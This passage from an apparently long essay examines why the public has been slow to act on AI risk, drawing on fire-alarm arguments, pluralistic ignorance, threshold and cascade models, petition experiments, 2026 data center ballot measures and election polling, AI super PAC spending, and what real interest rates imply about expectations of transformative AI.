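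People could also dispute any warning sign. When a computer does something that people thought required general intelligence, they can conclude that AI has become more general or that the task was easier than it looked. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess well without much general ability.

He also doubted that confident forecasts of slow progress had much basis. At a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One was that AI would not score 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The best results were then 50 to 60%. Within months a method had reached about 70%, which was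 still below the predicted limit but probably closer to it than the researcher had expected.

Some of what Yudkowsky wrote about the last years before AGI already looks wrong, if those are the years we are in. He expected the heads of major AI groups to go on publishing articles against worrying about extinction. In autumn 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. He also thought the signs would have to be blatant before respectable people dared to say that AGI might be 10 years off, whereas forecasts of a year or two now attract disagreement rather than ridicule. (He did call the scenario implausibly specific.)

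His more general prediction, that no sign would settle the matter, has held up well so far. Some researchers think AGI already exists and others expect it decades from now, partly because they define the term differently. Even the July break-in at Hugging Face did not noticeably change how much harm Americans expect from AI.

### Grace's reply

Grace agreed that being with others makes people slower to act on danger, but disputed that they need an alarm to get them to act. Real fire alarms often fail to do this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm also rang, and people sitting with calm actors still stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, ten people died in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke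 and the alarm.

She thought that when alarms do get people outside, common knowledge is seldom the main reason. Many alarms wake sleeping people. In schools and dormitories, people leave because an authority will be angry if they stay, or because the noise is unbearable. An alarm also gives cautious people a reason to cite besides their own fear. These effects don't require a single dramatic event. A worried employee who can cite a survey of AI researchers is in a somewhat better position than one who can only say that AI scares her, and a second survey helps a little more.

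Grace next argued that people have acted on other risks without any alarm to prompt them. Concern about damage to the ozone layer and about experiments with recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and spread through investigation and argument. She described the usual process as a gradual exchange in which someone asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another person sniffs and agrees, and a third goes to look. If someone finally leaves, the others have a little more reason to think there is a fire, and the next person can leave with less embarrassment.

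She also questioned whether groups are the ones making the mistake. Three people who each find the smoke doubtful have more evidence between them than one person does, and people on their own may panic over nothing. The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers knew there was no fire.

Even the embarrassment may have little to do with fear. Grace thought she would find it almost as hard to get up and leave if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. If people mainly dislike standing out, being around others should make them less cautious when caution is unusual, but more cautious once most of the others are being careful.

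Public opinion since then fits Grace's gradual process better than the idea that people are waiting for one signal, though imperfectly. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, the share had reached 55% and was still rising. Among older adults, most of the rise came in the first two years, and three more years of evidence and argument added little, so concern doesn't rise as steadily as Grace's model might suggest.

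Her point about having something to cite seems stronger after 2026, because people who worry about sounding hysterical can now quote the head of an AI company. But the US president opposes slowing AI down, so the country lacks the kind of authority that gets people to evacuate a dormitory.

Grace recommended building an alarm for AI by agreeing early on a measurable threshold and what to do when it is crossed, while nobody has to look frightened to do so. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is something like this, but Anthropic and Cotra gave different answers on whether the company had already crossed it.

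A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* made what may be the best objection to Grace. Most risks may well have no natural fire alarm, but that could be why societies handle them badly. The ozone layer and recombinant DNA show that people can manage a risk without one, but they don't show that people usually do so in time. Grace herself suspected that people would act together on AI too late.

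### Underestimating how many others agree

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. This may have happened among the students in the smoke-filled room, with each feeling uneasy but thinking the others were relaxed.

Climate policy provides the clearest large-scale evidence. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to guess what share of the country supported each of four climate policies and what share was worried about climate change. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year that used the same survey company and policy descriptions.

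| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, depending on the question. Both Democrats and Republicans underestimated support, and people were no better at judging opinion in their own state. Some of the error could come from people who had no idea and answered 50%. But the average guesses were all below 50%, so typical supporters of these policies thought they were in the minority when they were in a large majority.

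In a statement from Princeton University (2022), Sparkman described the mistake people make: "I support this but I think other people don't". They may then conclude that nothing can be done in a democracy, or change their own opinions to match the majority they imagine. The survey compared people's opinions with others' estimates of those opinions, so it can't show how many people stayed quiet because of this mistake.

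Polls on AI, like Pew's, mostly ask about people's own views, so they don't show whether Americans make the same mistake about AI. Researchers could test this by asking people what share of the country thinks AI is developing too fast and comparing the average guess with AP-NORC's 64%. The guesses might be low. Sparkman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's idea of public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed recently and policy hasn't caught up. But news outlets often report that most Americans distrust AI, and fights over data centers make the opposition visible, so someone who follows the news might even overestimate how worried her neighbors are.

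Legislators may also misjudge public concern. Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research in which many congressional staffers underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults call it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A senator who thinks the figure is four in ten will see much less reason to act.

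### How a crowd can stay still and then move

When people wait for others to act first, small differences between crowds can have very large effects. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a simple model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 act.

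If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The number of people who act falls from 100 to one, while the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A pollster could hardly tell the two crowds apart.

Pluralistic ignorance can also keep the original crowd from acting. Suppose people notice only half of those who act, an error about as large as the one in the climate survey (which concerned opinions rather than actions). The person with a threshold of 1 then won't act until two others have. Only one does, so the other 99 people never act, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

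The same arithmetic explains how a long period of inaction can end suddenly. If the person who wouldn't go second changes her mind, the other 98 follow, and it will look as if the whole public changed its mind overnight. The model can't be used to predict when this will happen, because nobody can measure thresholds precisely enough. It also leaves out a lot, including the fact that most people watch a few friends and colleagues rather than a whole crowd. Grace suggested that people in an auditorium would leave more readily if they were split into rooms of five, where it is easier to admit to being worried.

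*Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that opinion on AI could change in this way. People are bad at imagining hypothetical technologies, so those unconcerned about AGI are mostly thinking of chatbots that do nothing until someone types a question. They might react very differently to a system that had its own lasting goals and could act in the world. The post compares this with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when a few alarmed people forcefully told others to be alarmed too, and attitudes changed within weeks.

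That is a good reason not to treat today's polls as a forecast, but the argument is hard to test. AI agents now do hours of work without a person guiding them, and if the public stays calm about them, a defender of the argument can say they aren't yet the kind of AI it is about. Most people have also never used one. dvd's students hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a system they could see acting on its own.

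COVID-19 may be a misleading comparison as well. People could catch it from a neighbor, and governments closed schools and offices, so people didn't have to wait for each other to act first. Concern about AI may divide people before it leads them to act. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. Grace thought that taking sides can make it easier to voice a concern, since one's own side approves, but harder to reach general agreement. In threshold terms, a Republican might join in after seeing ten other Republicans act, but be put off by seeing a thousand Democrats do so.

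### When copying others makes sense

Treating other people's calm as evidence is often perfectly reasonable. How much it is worth depends on whether they reached their conclusions separately.

Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will threaten her job within five years. If ten colleagues each looked into the question separately, each with a 70% chance of getting it right, and all ten tell her there is no threat, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. She would have little reason to keep worrying. But if only one colleague looked into it and the other nine repeated what he said, Nora should still think there is a 30% chance that her job is in danger, even though she sees ten calm people in both cases.

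People can end up copying each other even when each of them reasons sensibly. Imagine that the colleagues speak in turn and the first two say there is no threat. The third has privately found signs of danger, but two opinions outweigh her one, so she reasonably says there is no threat either. The rest can't tell from her answer what she found, so each of them is in the same position she was and gives the same answer. Economists call this an information cascade. If the danger is real, the first two colleagues will both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and the office will then stay calm even if everybody else has found signs of it.

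Nora's real colleagues probably know a fair amount about how payroll departments adopt software, so she should take their calm about next year seriously. But they are unlikely to have independent information about how fast AI will improve over the next decade. Much of what they know about that will come from the same headlines and similar free chatbots, so she learns little more from hearing them all agree than from asking one of them.

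People who seem calm about AI may not be. Whatever Ron Theusch fears about self-driving trucks, someone who saw him driving his truck through Minnesota would see a man going to work as usual. He would behave much the same if he had never heard of AI, so other drivers can learn almost nothing about the danger from watching him.

People copy alarm too. If ten forecasters move their predicted dates earlier after reading METR's report and one another's posts, Nora learns little more from them than from the report alone.

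## From concern to petitions, protests and votes

Signing an online petition is about the easiest way to act on a worry about AI, but most people who say they would sign one don't. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 and let them choose among three real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but 320 people did, or 2.8% of the sample and about one in 15 of those who had said they would.

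Part of this gap comes from the survey itself. The polling company did not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so people got it only on the last screen of a 15-minute questionnaire. Some may also have disliked signing in public, although the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would feel exposed. Others probably said yes because doing so required nothing of them.

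### Three speeches about AI and jobs

Battiston and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether politicians could mobilize people by talking about AI. Before asking about the petition, they randomly assigned participants to read one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician, or to a control group that read nothing. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The speeches changed those shares as follows.

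| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is broader than this result. Only the optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign. The pessimistic speech, the closest to what a worried campaigner would say, had no clear effect. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3, so it may have helped a little. The result also covers only what people said they would do, because the researchers could not link the 320 real signatures to the speeches.

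It is also unclear whether the effect holds everywhere. In the United States, the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness to sign by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, the falls were between 1.4 and 3.0 points, and none was statistically significant. Chance could easily produce differences of this size between countries, so these results don't prove that Americans react differently.

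Two of the three groups that read a speech became less willing to sign petitions. A simple explanation is that people who have just read that AI will create jobs see less to petition about. This fits with the optimistic speech mainly reducing willingness to sign the petition to protect workers. Everyone who read a speech also had to answer questions about it correctly before going on, which the control group didn't, but annoyance at this can't explain the drop. Readers of the pessimistic speech had to answer questions too, and they were no less willing to sign than the control group.

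Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why party leaders in all three countries had said so little about AI. The balanced speech fits that explanation, since it increased demand for action while making people less willing to sign. The pessimistic speech fits less well, because a politician who gave it would have gained support for intervention with no visible downside. That gain might not have lasted, since the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later. About half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, but for most of them this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

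All three petitions were about work and wages. None mentioned AGI or extinction or called for slowing AI down, so the experiment can't show how many people would sign a petition about the forecasts that worry AI researchers most. The petitions also didn't specify which politicians should act or what policies they should adopt. Two years later, American voters voted on much more specific questions.

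### The data center measures

On November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), they favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Alex Lundry, who ran an online tracker of the measures, used a longer list and counted 46 out of 47, with the same single exception. In *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), he reports that about 260,000 people voted on them and that 73% chose the more restrictive side.

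The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) makes the votes sound more drastic than they were. Towns, townships and counties voted, not states, and few of them banned data centers outright. Lundry counts four blanket bans. The most common type of measure, with 14 examples, banned only facilities above a certain size, usually those drawing more than 25 megawatts. Seven towns in Maine voted for pauses, and ten votes elsewhere were advisory.

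Opposition was strongest when the question was most concrete. The restrictive side averaged 81% when voters were only giving their opinion on having data centers in the area, and 79% when they were deciding on a particular project. It averaged 51% on procedural rules that never mentioned data centers. The exception was one of these procedural votes, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could go ahead. The New Republic counts that as a win for the industry, but some of those voters may just have disliked extra procedure.

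These places are not typical of the country. A measure often reaches the ballot because local people are already angry enough to collect signatures for it. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that opponents of a proposed $6 billion data center in Wilmington, Ohio, needed at least 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of the land. That was 35% of the turnout in the last election for governor. They filed 1,529, or nearly half that turnout. Battiston and colleagues got 2.8% of their respondents to sign something. The people of Wilmington were protecting their own town, and many of them were probably asked to sign by a neighbor.

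They also kept going after they had apparently won. Lundry reports that the developer's deal fell apart over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still overturned the rezonings.

Other towns had voted earlier in the year. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to give themselves a say over large tax-funded development districts, which cities also use for data centers. A residents' group had collected the signatures for the measure, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Voters favored limits in all six local measures decided before November, Ballotpedia (2026) noted in October.

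National polls suggest that voters in many other towns would have done the same. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. The questions differed, so the figures don't measure the change exactly, but opposition had clearly grown.

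### Crucial to 23% and decisive for 1%

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered in the election. In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress. But at a webinar a week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an October NBC poll, 3% named data centers as the top issue (discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). In a New York Times and Siena poll that month, fewer than 1% did (cited by the Cato Institute, 2026).

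| What the poll asked about AI or data centers | Poll | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| How big a factor in your vote for Congress? | NBC exit poll | 23% crucial, 33% major | Lundry |
| Crucial to your vote? | AP Voter Poll | About 25% | Lundry |
| How much did candidates' positions influence your vote? | TrueDot | 57% "a lot" or "some" | Lundry |
| Did they influence it at all? (If so, how much?) | TrueDot | 33% influenced | Lundry |
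| Most important issue in your vote? | TrueDot | 3% | Lundry |
| Most important issue facing the country? | NBC, October | 3% | Reason |
| Most important issue in your vote for Congress? | New York Times/Siena | Under 1% | Cato Institute |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal | 1% | Mills |

All of these figures can be true at once. The NBC exit poll let voters rate any number of issues as crucial or major. Government corruption got 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74%, and immigration enforcement 73%, while AI and data centers came last at 56%. Those shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

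If the 23% of voters who called AI crucial had each also called four other issues crucial and then picked one of the five at random, about 4.6% of all voters would have picked AI. In the polls that allowed only one answer, 3% or less chose AI, so even voters who called AI crucial usually seem to have cared more about another issue.

Question wording matters even within one survey. TrueDot, which polled 1,952 registered voters for OpenAI just before the election, randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Apparently, many people will say an issue influenced them unless the pollster makes it easy to say it didn't. OpenAI's interest in hearing that voters don't care about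 data centers can't explain the 24-point gap, because both halves were part of the same poll.

An issue's low priority also matters much less in a vote on a local measure than in a race for Congress. TrueDot's voters ranked data centers 14th of 15 issues. If Nora ranks them 14th too, she will choose her representative for other reasons. But a local measure is only about the data center, so her opinion of it can decide her vote. Once she is in the voting booth, marking one more box takes a few seconds. A Republican can vote against the data center and still vote for every Republican on the ballot, as many evidently did.

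This is also why the landslides are weak evidence of how much people would give up to restrain AI. Voters did not have to choose between the measure and cheaper groceries or a candidate they liked. Some towns did give up tax revenue and construction jobs, but most of that loss was uncertain and spread over many people.

### Whether data centers helped Democrats win

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and several of their best-known winners had campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown, who beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio by about five points, ran ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Gina Hinojosa beat the governor of Texas after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. Climate Power, an advocacy group, publicized a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's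 *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

A party's advantage on an issue may not change many votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the causation could run the other way. President Trump had loudly promoted data centers, so people who had turned against him may have turned against data centers as well.

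Some evidence also points against an effect. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which meant the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to raise the subject.

Even a small effect could decide a close race, because a voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes. 33% of voters told TrueDot that data centers had influenced them. If one in twenty of those voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would move by 3.3 points. That would decide many seats but is less than Brown's lead in Ohio. Nobody has measured the real rate of switching, which would be hard to isolate in a year when voters were angry about prices, corruption and a war.

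### Money from inside the industry

The people who spent the most on AI issues in these elections were close to the industry. They gave through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, which favors stricter regulation, has received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future favors light federal rules that would override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

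By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates (59%) won, according to a syndicated report on NDTV Profit (2026). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races still uncalled. These success rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is well below the two groups' combined total, perhaps because the tracker leaves out some of their other spending.

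The contested races are more informative. In June, Public First spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not obviously gain an ally by defeating Bores. The spending may also have hurt the industry's side, because Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry from OpenAI's employees.

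In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Its groups spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

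This spending is a reaction to advanced AI by people who build it or invest in it. Amodei is acting on his own view of how soon AI will transform the world, so his money is not a sign of what the public thinks. The sum was also fairly small by the standards of that election, in which the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

Some politicians did talk to voters about the larger forecasts. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that tech billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own creation could cause human extinction. His remark was as much about the billionaires as about extinction, which may be why it suited a victory speech.

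### Marches and open letters

Far fewer people have marched over AI than have voted against data centers. PauseAI's record London protest drew only about 300 people. The campaign against data centers held a nationwide protest in the United States on July 18, 2026, according to a photo caption in Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026), but the caption and photo, from one California town, don't show how many people took part nationwide.

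Open letters have attracted more people. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and more than 30,000 people signed it. More than 100,000 signed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Unlike the data center measures, both letters are clearly a response to forecasts of advanced AI. But the signers came from all over the world, and more than twice as many people voted on data centers in a few dozen American communities on one day as signed the 2025 statement.

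### Electricity bills or artificial intelligence

Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centers would apply to any large, noisy building that uses a lot of power. In Monterey Park, California, where voters banned data centers in June, residents complained of noise, air pollution and higher electricity rates, Governing reports. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* found similar concerns, along with water use, behind signature drives in several other cities.

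When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In a survey described in Talking Points Memo, where people answered in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and only 10% utility costs. The share citing bills differed, probably because the questions were asked and the answers sorted differently, but in both surveys about one person in seven gave AI as a reason.

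The restrictive side could have won without the voters who mainly feared harm from AI. If they had made up 15% of the 73% who voted for restrictions, and all of them had stayed home, the restrictive side would still have won about 70% of the remaining votes. Only the closest contests would have changed, such as the one in Sprigg Township, Ohio, where a zoning measure passed with 53%.

Even the one-in-seven figure is too high an estimate of how many people were reacting to forecasts, because "harm from AI" can mean scams, chatbots that hurt children, or a company that collects too much data. One respondent who distrusted AI wanted it "better regulated" and proven safe before any massive deployment, which is reasonable to want whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never arrives.

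But people may not mention everything that influences them. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases might accept a higher electricity bill, but someone who expects it to take her job has no reason to, and she may tell a pollster about the bill because it is easier to explain.

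Jobs came up repeatedly at that webinar. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said young union members in Michigan feared spending years learning a trade only for AI to eliminate it. Their fear is a response to a forecast, though a loose one. He also heard a vaguer complaint that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of people's control. In TrueDot's poll, 28% of voters said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centers themselves had.

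Opposition can also come from people who think little of AI. When Buchanan told focus groups that data centers support services such as GPS navigation and Netflix, some participants answered that those already worked fine, so they saw no need for more. Someone who expected AI to soon do most office work could hardly argue that new data centers were unnecessary, but her neighbors might vote the same way she does because they expect AI to achieve little.

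The measures were mostly designed to protect a particular place. Limits of 25 megawatts are meant to protect the local grid, and a county in Kansas banned for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A company can respond by building somewhere else, and Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. If enough places refuse, AI development could slow down, whether or not voters intended it.

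Researchers could find out how much AI itself matters by describing the same proposed building to randomly chosen groups of residents. One group would read that it was an AI data center, another that it stored bank records and family photos, and a third that it was a factory. All three descriptions would list the same noise, jobs, and water and power use. Any extra opposition to the AI data center would show how much people's feelings about AI add to their dislike of the building. To find out whether those feelings come from forecasts, the researchers would also have to ask what each person expects AI to be able to do, and when.

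## Savings, careers and financial markets

One person's vote has almost no chance of changing AI policy, but someone who correctly foresees what AI will do to their job or savings gets most of the benefit themselves. They don't need to wait for others to act, and nobody else can save for them. Personal finances and financial markets should therefore be better evidence of what people expect than petitions are. This evidence is still hard to interpret, because two people who believe the same forecast may have good reason to do opposite things with their money.

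### Spending now or saving more

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that a person who expects transformative AI soon should save less. If AI makes her rich, an extra dollar will matter less to her later than it does now, and if AI kills everyone, her savings will be worth nothing. In their extreme example, someone sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as this year. If she borrows $10 at no interest, there is a 50% chance she will never repay it, so she repays $5 on average. She should keep borrowing at any interest rate below 100%.

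Someone who expects to share in the gains from AI has reason to save less now, but someone who expects AI to take her job and enrich the owners of AI companies should save more, preferably in shares. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) explores the possibility that households build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. An unchanged national saving rate is therefore weak evidence that nobody believes the forecasts, because some believers may be saving more while others save less.

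People change their plans when they learn how long they are likely to live. Chow and colleagues review research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. In an experiment there, people who learned they had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock. People who find out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that during the Cold War, people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, though Chow and colleagues think that evidence has severe limitations.

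A genetic test is much more convincing than an AI forecast, because AI forecasts differ by decades and doctors' interpretations of a test result don't. The research shows that people can act on the prospect of a shorter life, but not that they would do so because of a numerical estimate from a researcher at an AI company.

### Degrees and careers

Students who expect AI to take office jobs may still be right to get a degree. Suppose a degree costs $100,000, including lost wages, and raises a student's pay by $15,000 a year for 40 years, or $600,000 in total. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will eliminate this advantage six years after she graduates, leaving her with only $90,000 in extra pay. Her expected extra pay is $396,000 (0.6 × $600,000 + 0.4 × $90,000), nearly four times the cost. Ignoring interest, she would have to be about 98% sure of losing the advantage that early for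 the degree not to be worth it. So dvd's students, many of whom expected AI to have taken the jobs they wanted by graduation, weren't necessarily contradicting themselves by staying enrolled.

Changes in what people study are also hard to interpret. A student who leaves computer science because last year's graduates can't find work is reacting to the job market, whether or not she has heard of AGI. One who avoids accounting while firms are still eager to hire accountants is more likely to be reacting to a forecast. The two causes should also affect total enrollment differently. Scarce jobs may raise it, because students give up less pay by staying in education, while a forecast of AGI makes a long degree less attractive. If enrollment fell in long degrees for occupations that were still hiring well, forecasts would be a likely reason. A shift from programming to nursing after a wave of layoffs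 at technology companies would be much weaker evidence that students were responding to forecasts.

Enrollment records are still better evidence than surveys of people's plans. In Golin and Rauh's study, fearful workers only said they intended to retrain. Signing a petition takes far less effort than retraining, yet most people who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign one didn't.

In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin said that people in San Francisco were staking tens of billions of dollars and their careers on the belief that another industrial revolution was coming soon. Their career choices are only moderate evidence of that belief, because a job at an AI company can pay very well even if AGI is decades away.

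### How a boom or extinction would affect interest rates

Financial markets combine the decisions of many people who have a lot of money at stake. Chow and colleagues look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. They focus on long-term rates because central banks strongly influence short-term ones.

Imagine an investor deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. A dollar next year is worth less to her if she is impatient, if she might be dead by then, or if she will be richer and need it less. The interest rate has to make up for all three, or people would want to borrow more than others were willing to lend. The simplest version of this idea is the Ramsey rule:

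r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ (rho) is impatience, including the yearly risk of death. σ (sigma) measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth about 1% less to someone after their consumption rises by 1%.

Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. If people expect 2% growth, the interest rate should be 3%. If they are sure that AI will raise growth to 30%, the rate should be 31%. If they expect growth to stay at 2% but come to believe there is a 1% yearly risk of extinction, ρ rises to 2% and the interest rate to 4%. The Anthropic safety researcher's forecast implies a yearly risk of roughly 1%. Even if every investor agreed with that forecast, interest rates might rise by only about a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other influences on rates.

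Chow and colleagues also calculated how much various beliefs about the arrival of transformative AI would add to the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed an 85% chance that it would bring 30% growth and a 15% chance that it would cause extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
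| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 13 points |

The split between good and bad outcomes hardly affects the interest rate. In the 45% case, raising the risk of extinction on arrival from zero to 100% increases the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a future dollar is worth very little to people who expect to be either extremely rich or dead.

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong.

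The argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) depends on interest rates following expected growth. The paper found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. This contradicts some other recent research, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think measured expected inflation badly. But the periods they compared overlap and the four economies often move together, so they had fewer independent cases than their graphs suggest. Real rates in their data also never went above 5%, so the data don't show how investors behave when they expect growth of 30%.

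### Reading the rate in 2026

By the day of Halperin's interview, the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, its highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought the rise was probably due to central banks fighting inflation. In his view, the rate still showed that investors had little confidence in 30% growth within the next decade or two, but it could hardly show whether they expected 5% growth.

A rate of 2.75% may be compatible with even a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues' model gives a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, so at face value 2.75% means that investors expect none. But in 2022 the actual rate was already 1.2 percentage points below the model's figure. If other influences still lower the rate by that much, its rise since 2022 is about what the model gives for a 20% chance by 2043. A 50% chance within ten years is much harder to reconcile with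 the rate, with or without that adjustment.

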